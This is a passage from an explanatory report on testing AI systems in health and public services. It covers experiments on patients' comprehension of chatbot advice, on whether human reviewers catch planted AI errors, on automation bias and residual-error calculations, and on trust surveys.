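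Simulators may improve. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) argues for training them on human data instead of asking an ordinary assistant to play a role. For now, *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions, proposes its benchmark as a screening step before tests with real patients. It includes a "simulated comprehension score" for the simulated patient. Using the benchmark this way seems about right. If even a cooperative simulated patient comes away misinformed, the team should investigate before recruiting anyone. A good score only means that the chatbot is ready for a test with people.

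### Old models, invented patients

The trial ran between August and October 2024, so all three models are now well out of date. According to The Star, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company has retired the version used in the trial. The spokesperson also said that current models are much better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

Scores for models tested alone have risen. A Gemini model reached 97.4% on US medical licensing questions in a 2026 comparison, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Advice on how urgently to seek care has been less reliable. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, understated the urgency of 52% of clear emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*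 found that GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three made major safety errors.

None of those results shows what a patient would understand or do. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with members of the public and 2026 models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) varied how researchers put the cases to newer models, but had no human participants. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google offered 5,960 US adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Users of the two specially designed versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. The study did not test whether they had understood anything correctly.

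More follow-up questions from the chatbot should reduce the first loss in the Oxford trial, because they would prompt users to mention details such as the sudden onset or location of the pain. They would help less with the second, since a user can report every symptom and still pick the wrong suggestion from the reply. The trial's percentages should not be applied to a current product, but they are a good reason to measure the same gap there.

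Another objection is that the patients were invented. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation network at Stanford University, pointed out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Participants earned £2.25, so they had little reason to persist, and they knew only what was in the description. Someone in real pain would probably ask more questions and could answer the chatbot's questions from experience.

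Bean and colleagues accept that written scenarios leave out urgency and stress. But their participants could send as many messages as they liked, so the design did not prevent longer conversations. Participants could also consult a doctor-written account of their symptoms, an advantage real patients lack. The control group worked from the same invented cases, so lack of motivation alone does not easily explain why that group did better.

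The artificial setting may still have hurt the chatbots more than the search engines, especially any chatbot that asks for details the scenario does not supply. The size and direction of the error in live use are therefore unknown. The researchers recommend moving to more realistic conditions once a system succeeds with scenarios. An approver could reasonably require a scenario test before a pilot, since it exposes nobody to harm.

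### Explanations and confidence

Changing how a system presents its answers might reduce the second loss. Researchers have tried several ways, but many of their experiments measure whether people like or trust the result. A review of health chatbots, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care. These studies relied mainly on people's reports of their own views and use.

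Two older studies made researchers cautious about explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices using a simple statistical model. Participants who could see how a small model worked were better at predicting its output, but no better at deciding when to follow it. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. Both studies predate chatbots that can write a fluent justification for almost any answer.

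Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested that kind of explanation in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers knew which answers were correct, so they could score these estimates. They also had the model's internal confidence, a probability that chatbot users do not normally see.

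The study looked at two gaps between people's confidence and the model's. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely their confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, if people say they are 90% sure of a set of answers, about 90% of those answers should be right. The discrimination gap is how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than people's confidence does.

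With the models' usual explanations, participants overestimated how often the answers were correct. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers had the models open with wording that matched their internal confidence, such as an admission of uncertainty when confidence was low, both gaps narrowed.

This is good evidence that wording can improve one part of comprehension, knowing how sure an answer is. It is a limited guide to current products. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and they were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the researchers chose questions across the whole range of confidence. Participants who expected higher accuracy may have had good reason to, based on ordinary use of chatbots. The remedy also depends on the model's internal confidence being reliable, since doubt expressed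 in the wrong places would mislead users further.

### Links, warnings and plain language

Services such as GOV.UK Chat provide source links, which let users check an answer. The links help only if the user opens the page and recognises a mismatch. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) has a suitable design for testing this. Participants answer medical questions with ordinary search results, with an AI overview above the results, or with an additional chatbot that helps them judge sources. Systematic reviews have established the answers, so the researchers can score what participants believe at the end.

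The Oxford trial gives weak evidence that access to sources is not enough. Command R+, the model that searched the web, mentioned a relevant condition in more conversations than either of the other models, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions on average. The models also differed in other ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of searching. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that doctors also made errors even with cited passages beside each answer.

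Warnings are easy to add and nearly universal, but testing whether they improve understanding is harder. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied how messages about risk affect people who look for health information with AI. It measured trust in the models, trust compared with ordinary search, and confidence in decisions about whether to rely on an answer. These are all opinions, so a warning that lowers trust in every answer equally would change all three measures without helping anyone see which answer is wrong.

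The evidence on plain-language summaries is better because researchers have tested readers with factual questions. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people without medical training on summaries of health research. Each person read three summaries written by experts. For three other topics, they first asked a chatbot questions, and it then wrote a summary tailored to them. After each summary, they answered questions by selecting all the correct statements.

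Participants scored an average of 9.83 points with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.21 to 1.39 points, so the gain is probably real but may be small. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised version and 13 did worse. The chance to ask questions may explain some of the gain, and so may practice, because everyone read the expert summaries first. Only 50 of the 128 people who qualified finished the study, and they may have been unusually persistent.

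Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, including how easy they were to understand. But a person's ratings did not correlate with their test score. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by Guo and colleagues in 2025, in which readers rated AI and human summaries similarly but understood the human ones better. These results give an approver strong reason not to accept "users found it clear" as evidence of comprehension.

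A comprehension score doesn't measure accuracy, because a reader can understand a false statement. In a separate part of the study, Chan and colleagues had models write summaries to fit a reader's profile and checked the explanations that the models added. When GPT-4o received a structured profile, the share of added explanations that an automatic check could confirm against medical literature fell from 67% to 52%. Specialists therefore have to check that the text is accurate before a team tests whether people understand it.

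### Building a test for a benefits chatbot

A team can apply the same methods to a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. Guardian's Allowance, a British payment for people raising a child whose parents have died, is a useful example. The Open Data Institute, a research body, ran more than 22,000 prompts about public services through several models. One model wrongly stated that a guardian could not receive the allowance while getting other benefits for the child, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The institute also found that long answers often buried the key facts. It checked the answers against official sources but did not test what readers understood from them.

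Suppose the chatbot gives a correct answer to a woman who is raising her orphaned grandson and already receives another benefit for him. For each part of comprehension, the team writes down what she must be able to say and the misreading that would do the most harm.

| Part of comprehension | What she must be able to state | Dangerous misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | She may qualify, and the other benefit does not rule her out. | She already gets money for the boy, so she cannot claim. |
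| Certainty | This is general information, and officials will decide her claim. | The chatbot has approved the payment, so she can start spending it. |
| Next step | She has to submit a claim, and she knows where. | The conversation counted as her claim. |

The first and third misreadings are the most dangerous because she would never apply and the department would have no record that anything had gone wrong.

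Participants should get her circumstances as a short story that includes some irrelevant details, and then write their own questions to the chatbot. If the team supplies a well-formed question, it removes the step at which many of the Oxford participants failed. Three randomly assigned groups would make the results easier to interpret:

- one group talks to the live chatbot;
- one group reads a fixed answer that specialists have checked;
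- one group uses the ordinary government web pages.

If people understand the fixed answer but do badly with the live chatbot, the likely causes are missing information and answers that vary, and the chatbot may need to ask more questions. If they do badly with both, the team should rewrite the answer. Comparing the chatbot with the web pages shows whether it improves on what people already have. To find out whether users would reject a wrong answer, the team also needs to plant errors.

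Open questions should come first, such as "What would you do tomorrow?", because a list of options can give the answer away. Easy options also inflate the score. *Translating Legalese* (2023) tested summaries of court opinions partly by asking readers which of two ways the decision went, a question that half of them would get right by guessing. It is better to change the case slightly and ask whether a neighbour in a similar position could claim. Participants should also say how sure they are of each answer, since people who are confidently wrong are unlikely to check further.

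The team and the accountable owner should agree on the pass mark before they see any results. Otherwise a team that hoped for 90% and got 82% may decide that 80% is enough. The mark should depend on how much harm a misunderstanding could cause. For this chatbot, they might require that at least 90% of participants state all three points, that the chatbot group does at least as well as the web-page group, and that fewer than 2% leave with a belief that would stop them from claiming.

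The last requirement largely determines the size of the test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, the team needs about 150 participants in the chatbot group if none of them makes the error, and about 240 if one does.

An average can also hide a group that fails. *CARE-Bench* cites a national survey in which 36% of American adults had basic or lower health literacy. Chan and colleagues, who recruited online, acknowledge that their participants may have been more health-literate than the public. All the participants answered the study's numeracy question correctly. The benefits team would need to recruit enough people who struggle with official letters that it could report that group's results separately, and would need to require a pass from that group as well.

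## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Many organisations approve an AI system on the promise that a person will check its output. The Home Office relies on this promise for its asylum summariser, as do agencies whose staff see an algorithm's score before they decide a case. Researchers can test whether reviewers catch errors by giving them outputs with known errors and counting how many they reject. The results vary widely, partly because experiments measure different things.

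### Green's critique and the replies to it

The best-known argument against relying on human review is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some protect an official's discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

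Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. First, they assume abilities nobody has shown reviewers to have. In the research Green reviews, people often follow wrong advice and override good advice, and they struggle to tell the two apart. Second, because of this, a policy that promises oversight makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who should have caught the mistake.

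Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The justification and the evidence would then go to public review.

Some evidence suggests that human reviewers can catch AI errors, and Green acknowledges part of it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of the wrong risk scores they received. They could compare each score with their own information about the family.

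Defenders of human review can also argue that a reviewer who catches two errors in five still prevents some harm, provided they don't change too many correct outputs to wrong ones. Some reasons to involve a person have little to do with accuracy. European data protection law, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, however accurate the system is.

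These are fair points, but they don't refute most of Green's argument. Green says that agencies should not count the reviewer as a safeguard until they have evidence that the review works, not that they should remove the reviewer.

### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran one of the largest tests with working professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. These people became the "applicants", and the researchers knew how each had performed.

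The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict performance. The "generic" model used gender and nationality among its inputs, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model excluded both characteristics.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. One group decided alone, one had the fair system's grades, and one had the generic system's grades. The researchers told the last group that the system used gender and nationality and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

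The warning made no visible difference. The professionals followed the two systems equally, but neither closely. Even when two applicants' grades differed by two points, they picked the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the system.

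The generic system still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair system, while with the generic system professionals favoured men. The generic system also pushed choices against Italians. A system that sways only one choice in twenty can have this effect if it nearly always pushes in the same direction.

This helps explain how two summaries from the Commission's staff can both fit the data, although they seem to disagree. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one, so oversight alone does not prevent discrimination.

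Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether professionals can spot a plain mistake, because participants earned money for choosing strong performers, not for being fair, and the generic system was the more accurate of the two (about 92% against 85%). In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

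### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Gaudeul and colleagues cite an earlier set of experiments in the Netherlands on advice in the public sector. Participants had to judge a teacher, given a prediction of the teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

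In a second experiment, the source of the advice again made no significant difference, but participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it agrees with what they already believe about a group.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a scandal in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The civil servants again showed no automation bias, and this time there was no selective adherence either. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement might fade as officials forget the scandal.

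In these experiments, a finding of "no automation bias" means only that people deferred no more to a machine's advice than to a person's. People who defer too readily to both would pass this test but still let wrong outputs through. An agency about to launch a tool would learn more from comparing how people respond to right and wrong advice from that tool.

Selective adherence also makes override rates less informative, whether before launch or in a live system. A reviewer who rejects 10% of outputs may look independent but may do so mainly when they are inclined to favour the applicant.

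### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medical researchers have more often compared the effects of right and wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the clearest figures, which come from an experiment on breast X-rays by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 images on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with a suggested grade beside each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

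When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of images graded correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The radiologists could see the images throughout and could normally grade them.

The system was simulated, though the radiologists believed it was a new AI product. Its advice was only a grade, without the fluent justification a language model would supply.

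*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for those with unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

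That average covers all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice, so the loss on the altered cases was probably larger. The doctors knew about the weaknesses of language models and did not have to look at the advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Incorrect AI recommendations made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided. According to the review, correct recommendations improved their accuracy by a factor of ten, though this must refer to odds unless their unaided accuracy was 10% or lower.

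Doctors can also underuse good advice from AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six cases in an hour. Those with a language model scored a median of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

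*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that found less sign of doctors deferring to AI. The trial tested PreA, a chatbot that supports referrals from primary care to specialists. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes written by doctors who had PreA's help from notes written by doctors who did not. It did little better than chance, and the two sets of notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments.

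That conclusion seems too strong, because nobody planted errors in PreA's output. If its assessments usually matched what a doctor would have concluded, the notes would look alike whether the doctor had thought independently or copied. The trial is reassuring about ordinary cases, but it does not show what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scoring systems, the paper compared them using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

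People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

The average combines opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). These results are directly relevant to human review because in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

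One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People corrected most of the AI's mistakes on the bird images, but on the hotel reviews they introduced more mistakes than they removed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and that people who are barely better than chance have no basis for overruling it.

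This is a problem for approvers because an agency has the most reason to buy a system that outperforms its staff, and staff are least likely to improve such a system's output by checking it.

The experiments' results varied greatly, and known differences between the experiments explain only part of the variation. Most used laboratory tasks in which people chose from fixed options, and all came out before mid-2023, so few can have involved a modern language model. On tasks in which people wrote or made something, people and AI together did somewhat better than either alone (g = 0.19), but the gain was not statistically significant. Reviewing a summary is somewhere between choosing from fixed options and making something.

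### Why the results conflict

The radiologists followed wrong advice most of the time, while the hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany hardly followed advice at all. One likely reason is that the radiologists had watched the system get ten images right in a row. The professionals received no feedback on whether the recommendations they saw were any good, and complained about that in the interviews.

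The kind of judgement probably mattered as well. A breast image has a correct grade, and a radiologist who disagrees with a seemingly reliable system may doubt their own reading. Choosing between two job applicants feels more personal. Participants in the Commission's study thought they were better than an AI at weighing an individual case and judging soft qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview.

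Error rates in the experiments were also much higher than in a live service. Thirty per cent of the later suggestions to the radiologists were wrong, as were half of those to the doctors in the group with planted errors. If a live system errs 5% of the time, a reviewer sees 19 good outputs for every bad one. Frequent errors may make participants more alert, in which case the experiments overstate how well reviewers catch errors. But an official who knows that a real person's claim is at stake may take more care than a volunteer with an invented case.

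A reviewer can over-rely and under-rely on AI on the same day. An agency therefore needs to measure both how often its reviewers reject wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones.

### The error that remains after review

With those two figures and two others, an approver can estimate how many errors will survive. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *H* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *F* the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. When reviewers reject an output, they must decide the case themselves, and *r* is their error rate on those cases. The error rate after review is then:

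*e*(1 − *H*) + [*eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*]*r*

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses. The brackets contain all the cases the reviewer takes over, rightly or wrongly, and *r* is the share of those cases that the reviewer gets wrong.

If a system decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 5% wrong, it makes 500 errors. A reviewer who rejects 40% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the 9,500 right ones would catch 200 errors, miss 300, and also reject 475 correct decisions. The 675 rejected claims would then need a decision by hand, and a 10% error rate at that stage would leave about 68 of them wrong. In total, about 368 claims (3.7%) would end in error, roughly a quarter fewer than without review.

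Suppose a less discerning reviewer rejects 20% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. This reviewer misses 400 errors, decides 1,050 cases themselves, and gets 105 of those wrong. The total is 505 errors, slightly more than with no review. The reviewer would still look more active in the records than the first one, because they override more outputs.

| Situation | *e* | *H* | *F* | *r* | Error after review |
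|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning reviewer | 5% | 40% | 5% | 10% | 3.7% |
| Less discerning reviewer | 5% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5.1% |
| Discerning reviewer, harder cases | 5% | 40% | 5% | 30% | 5.0% |
| Discerning reviewer, better system | 1% | 40% | 5% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Discerning reviewer, weak system | 23% | 40% | 5% | 10% | 15.1% |

Review reduces errors only if it catches more than it creates. Rearranging the formula gives the condition:

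*H*/*F* > (1 − *e*)*r* / [*e*(1 − *r*)]

With *e* at 5% and *r* at 10%, reviewers must reject wrong outputs at more than 2.1 times the rate at which they reject right ones. The discerning reviewer's ratio of 8 is well above that threshold, while the other reviewer's ratio of 2 is just below it. If *e* falls to 1%, the required ratio rises to 11, and even the discerning reviewer does slight harm. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern when the AI was better than the people.

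*r* deserves more attention than it usually gets, because officials also make mistakes. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of decisions in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system are wrong. If *r* is 30%, the discerning reviewer provides no benefit. The cases that reviewers take over may also be harder than average.

The last row of the table uses a realistic error rate for a difficult subject. The best model on the leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that tests models, answered 77% of questions about food stamps correctly. Review by the same discerning person would cut the error rate from 23% to about 15%, a large improvement that still leaves roughly one answer in seven wrong.

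The radiologists could grade an image correctly only by rejecting the wrong suggestion, so *H* was at least 20% in the least experienced group and at least 46% in the most experienced. The 40% in the example is therefore not pessimistic.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, although refusing asylum to someone in danger is worse than asking for an unnecessary document. An agency can account for this by running the calculation separately for each kind of error. The formula also assumes that every output is either right or wrong and that the reviewer looks at all of them, but in many services reviewers see only a selection.

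### Which outputs reach the reviewer

Human reviewers often see only an AI system's low-confidence outputs. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested how much this arrangement depends on technical settings. Yorke used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions from members of Parliament to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, running it in eight configurations that an organisation might reasonably choose. These differed in, among other things, whether the prompt contained examples and whether the model reasoned before answering.

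The eight were almost equally accurate when measured against human coders' labels, ranging from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, flagging any output with a confidence score below 0.99 for human review. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

Under Yorke's default configuration, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, and 83.6% of the rest were correct, so about two thirds of the errors would have reached a reviewer. When the configuration asked the model to reason step by step, the rule flagged 0.9% of outputs, so fewer than 3% of the errors could have reached one. Even with a perfect reviewer, the error rate would have been about 31% in that configuration, compared with roughly 10% in the default.

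An organisation could lose nearly all of its human review by changing a prompt, even if the model, its accuracy and the written policy ("staff review uncertain outputs") stayed the same.

Part of this range may come from how Yorke extracted the score, which was the highest probability for a topic code at one point in the model's output. When the model reasons first, that point may come before its final answer, so the score may have little to do with the answer. Yorke acknowledges this and does not claim that reasoning makes models overconfident. A real agency could still make the same mistake, and would notice only if it checked how many errors its rule caught.

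The experiment covers one task and one older model. No one reviewed the flagged outputs, so the results show which errors a reviewer would have had the chance to catch, not how many they would have caught. The human labels are also not always right, since some questions fit more than one topic.

### Attempts to improve detection

Training is the first remedy organisations try. The doctors in the 2025 trial had received 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, but planted errors still lowered their scores substantially. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. Green interprets the wider research as showing that training only partly works. An agency that offers training as a safeguard should test reviewers after the course, as the FDA expects device makers to do when they rely on training.

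Asking reviewers to decide before they see the output has better support, and Green accepts that it can help. The reviewer forms an independent view and can then compare it with the output. But an asylum caseworker would have to read the transcript before opening the summary, which would use up most of the 23 minutes the tool saves. A ministry could still require this for a random sample of cases, which would also show how often summaries leave out something the caseworker had noticed.

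Giving reviewers more information about an AI's output has had disappointing results. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The professionals in the Commission's study could see how much each characteristic, including gender and nationality, had contributed to an applicant's grade, yet they followed the biased system as much as the fair one.

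Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, designed a more specific signal for a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the doctors learn how accurate the model is in general, and a colour then shows the model's confidence in each case. The colours are meant to direct scrutiny to the doubtful cases. This depends on the colours being right, because a confident error would carry a reassuring colour and might be even harder to catch than it would be without the colour.

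An agency could also run two or more versions of a system and alert the reviewer when their answers differ. Yorke's data suggest roughly what this would catch. The eight configurations disagreed on 24% of the questions, which contained a little under half of the default configuration's errors. On the other errors, all eight gave the same wrong label. Versions of one model tend to share its mistakes, so models from different developers might do better. Reviewers should also know that agreement is weak evidence, because when all eight configurations agreed, they still differed from the human coders 21% of the time.

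Giving overloaded staff more time may not stop them from missing AI errors. The doctors in the 2025 trial had 75 minutes for six cases, more than many officials get, and the planted errors still misled them. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*. Neither the 2025 trial nor the 2024 one varied the time allowed, so they do not show how much worse a rushed reviewer would do.

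Extra time is more likely to help if the reviewer can use it to check something. People defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a reason to make checking easier, for example by linking a summary to the transcript, although links alone don't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors.

A more radical change is to give the AI only the parts of the task at which it is clearly better, instead of asking people to check complete decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that divided the work this way in advance. The average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could be due to chance.

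No remedy works reliably, so an agency has to test its own reviewers with its own tool. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, evaluated its benefits chatbot partly through a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers saw AI-generated answers to hypothetical client questions based on real experience. An agency can estimate *H* and *F* by running a similar trial with errors planted among the answers.

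If the true value of *H* is around 40%, only about 90 independent judgements of wrong outputs are needed to estimate it to within ten percentage points. In practice the agency needs more, because judgements by the same caseworker are not independent. It also needs enough correct outputs to estimate *F*, since a small change in *F* affects many cases. In the example of 10,000 claims, each extra percentage point sends another 95 correct outputs back for a person to decide.

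## Surveys of trust and public acceptance

Trials with planted errors take preparation and staff time, so many organisations instead ask people in surveys whether they trust a system. Surveys are easier to run, and they can reach people who will never use the system but will be affected by its results. However, they measure attitudes, which may not match what people do with an output or how well the system works.

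### How researchers measure trust

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven statements, such as "the system is dependable", express trust, and five express distrust. The designers treated trust and distrust as opposites, so researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 ratings into one score.

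The scale predates modern AI, and researchers usually adapt it by changing a few words. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether it still works. They had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, then fill in the questionnaire. A single score fitted the answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably.

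The difference matters for a tool like the asylum summariser. A caseworker may trust it not to invent facts but suspect that it leaves some out. Suppose this caseworker rates every statement 6. Reversing the distrust ratings turns them into 2s, which gives a single score of 4.3. A colleague with no strong view, who rates everything 4, scores 4.0. The scores are almost the same, although only the first caseworker has a reason to check for omissions.

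Scharowski and colleagues also caution against single questions and questionnaires that researchers write themselves, because few researchers check their quality and the results are hard to compare across studies. Even so, most public surveys about AI rely on single questions.

Whichever questionnaire a team uses, the aim is calibrated trust rather than a high score. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. If a summariser often omits arrests, its users should distrust it. The users in the asylum pilot who were not fully confident in the summaries may have been the best calibrated.

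### Equal trust, unequal reliance

Suppose two teams of caseworkers each review 100 summaries, of which 80 are complete and 20 omit an important fact. Each team has an average trust score of 5.2 out of 7 and accepts 80 summaries.

| | Caseworker accepts it | Caseworker rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary is complete | Appropriate reliance (Team A: 78, Team B: 64) | Under-reliance (Team A: 2, Team B: 16) |
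| Summary omits a fact | Over-reliance (Team A: 2, Team B: 16) | Appropriate reliance (Team A: 18, Team B: 4) |

Team A responds appropriately to 96 summaries and Team B to 68. Team B accepts four in five summaries whether or not they are complete, so its review does not separate complete summaries from incomplete ones. Neither the trust score nor the override rate, which is 20% for both teams, would reveal this difference.

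*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and concluded that trust scores do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Ten studies classified decisions much as the table does. Another ten used a stricter method that also records what people thought before they saw the AI's advice.

The stricter method counts only cases in which a person's first judgement and the advice disagree. It measures how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who were right reject wrong advice. It excludes the caseworker who had already noticed both arrests and accepts a summary that mentions both, because agreeing with it shows little about how the caseworker treats advice. But the method requires people to make a judgement before they see the tool's output, and at work many people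 open the output first. Twenty of the 22 studies also used participants without relevant expertise.

People who say they trust a system more also tend to say they rely on it more. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), people who supervised an autonomous system rated their trust in it and their reliance on it. On average, each extra point of trust went with 0.63 more points of reliance, and reliance ratings varied more among people with low trust. Because both ratings are self-reported, part of the agreement may come from people giving similar answers to similar questions.

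*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found that a person's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. The study instead asked participants to rate their trust after each decision and compared each rating with what they did next. The researchers expected people to accept more wrong advice when their trust was high and reject more right advice when it was low. If that pattern holds, a campaign to raise trust in a tool would lead people to reject less right advice but accept more wrong advice.

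People sometimes use an AI system because they have no choice. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses "reliance without trust", in which someone depends on a system they trust very little or not at all. A caseworker whose manager expects everyone to use an AI summariser could be in this position.

### Programmers who felt faster

Surveys also ask users whether a tool has improved their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed how wrong the answers can be. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip determined whether the programmers could use AI on each task.

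Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The study still relied partly on self-report, because the programmers reported their own working times. They could say how long a task had taken, but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. Random assignment allowed the study to compare times with and without AI, whereas users answering a survey question such as "How much time does this tool save you?" must estimate the difference themselves.

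The slowdown appears to have ended. METR (2026), in a February 2026 update on a second experiment, estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for programmers from the original study and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

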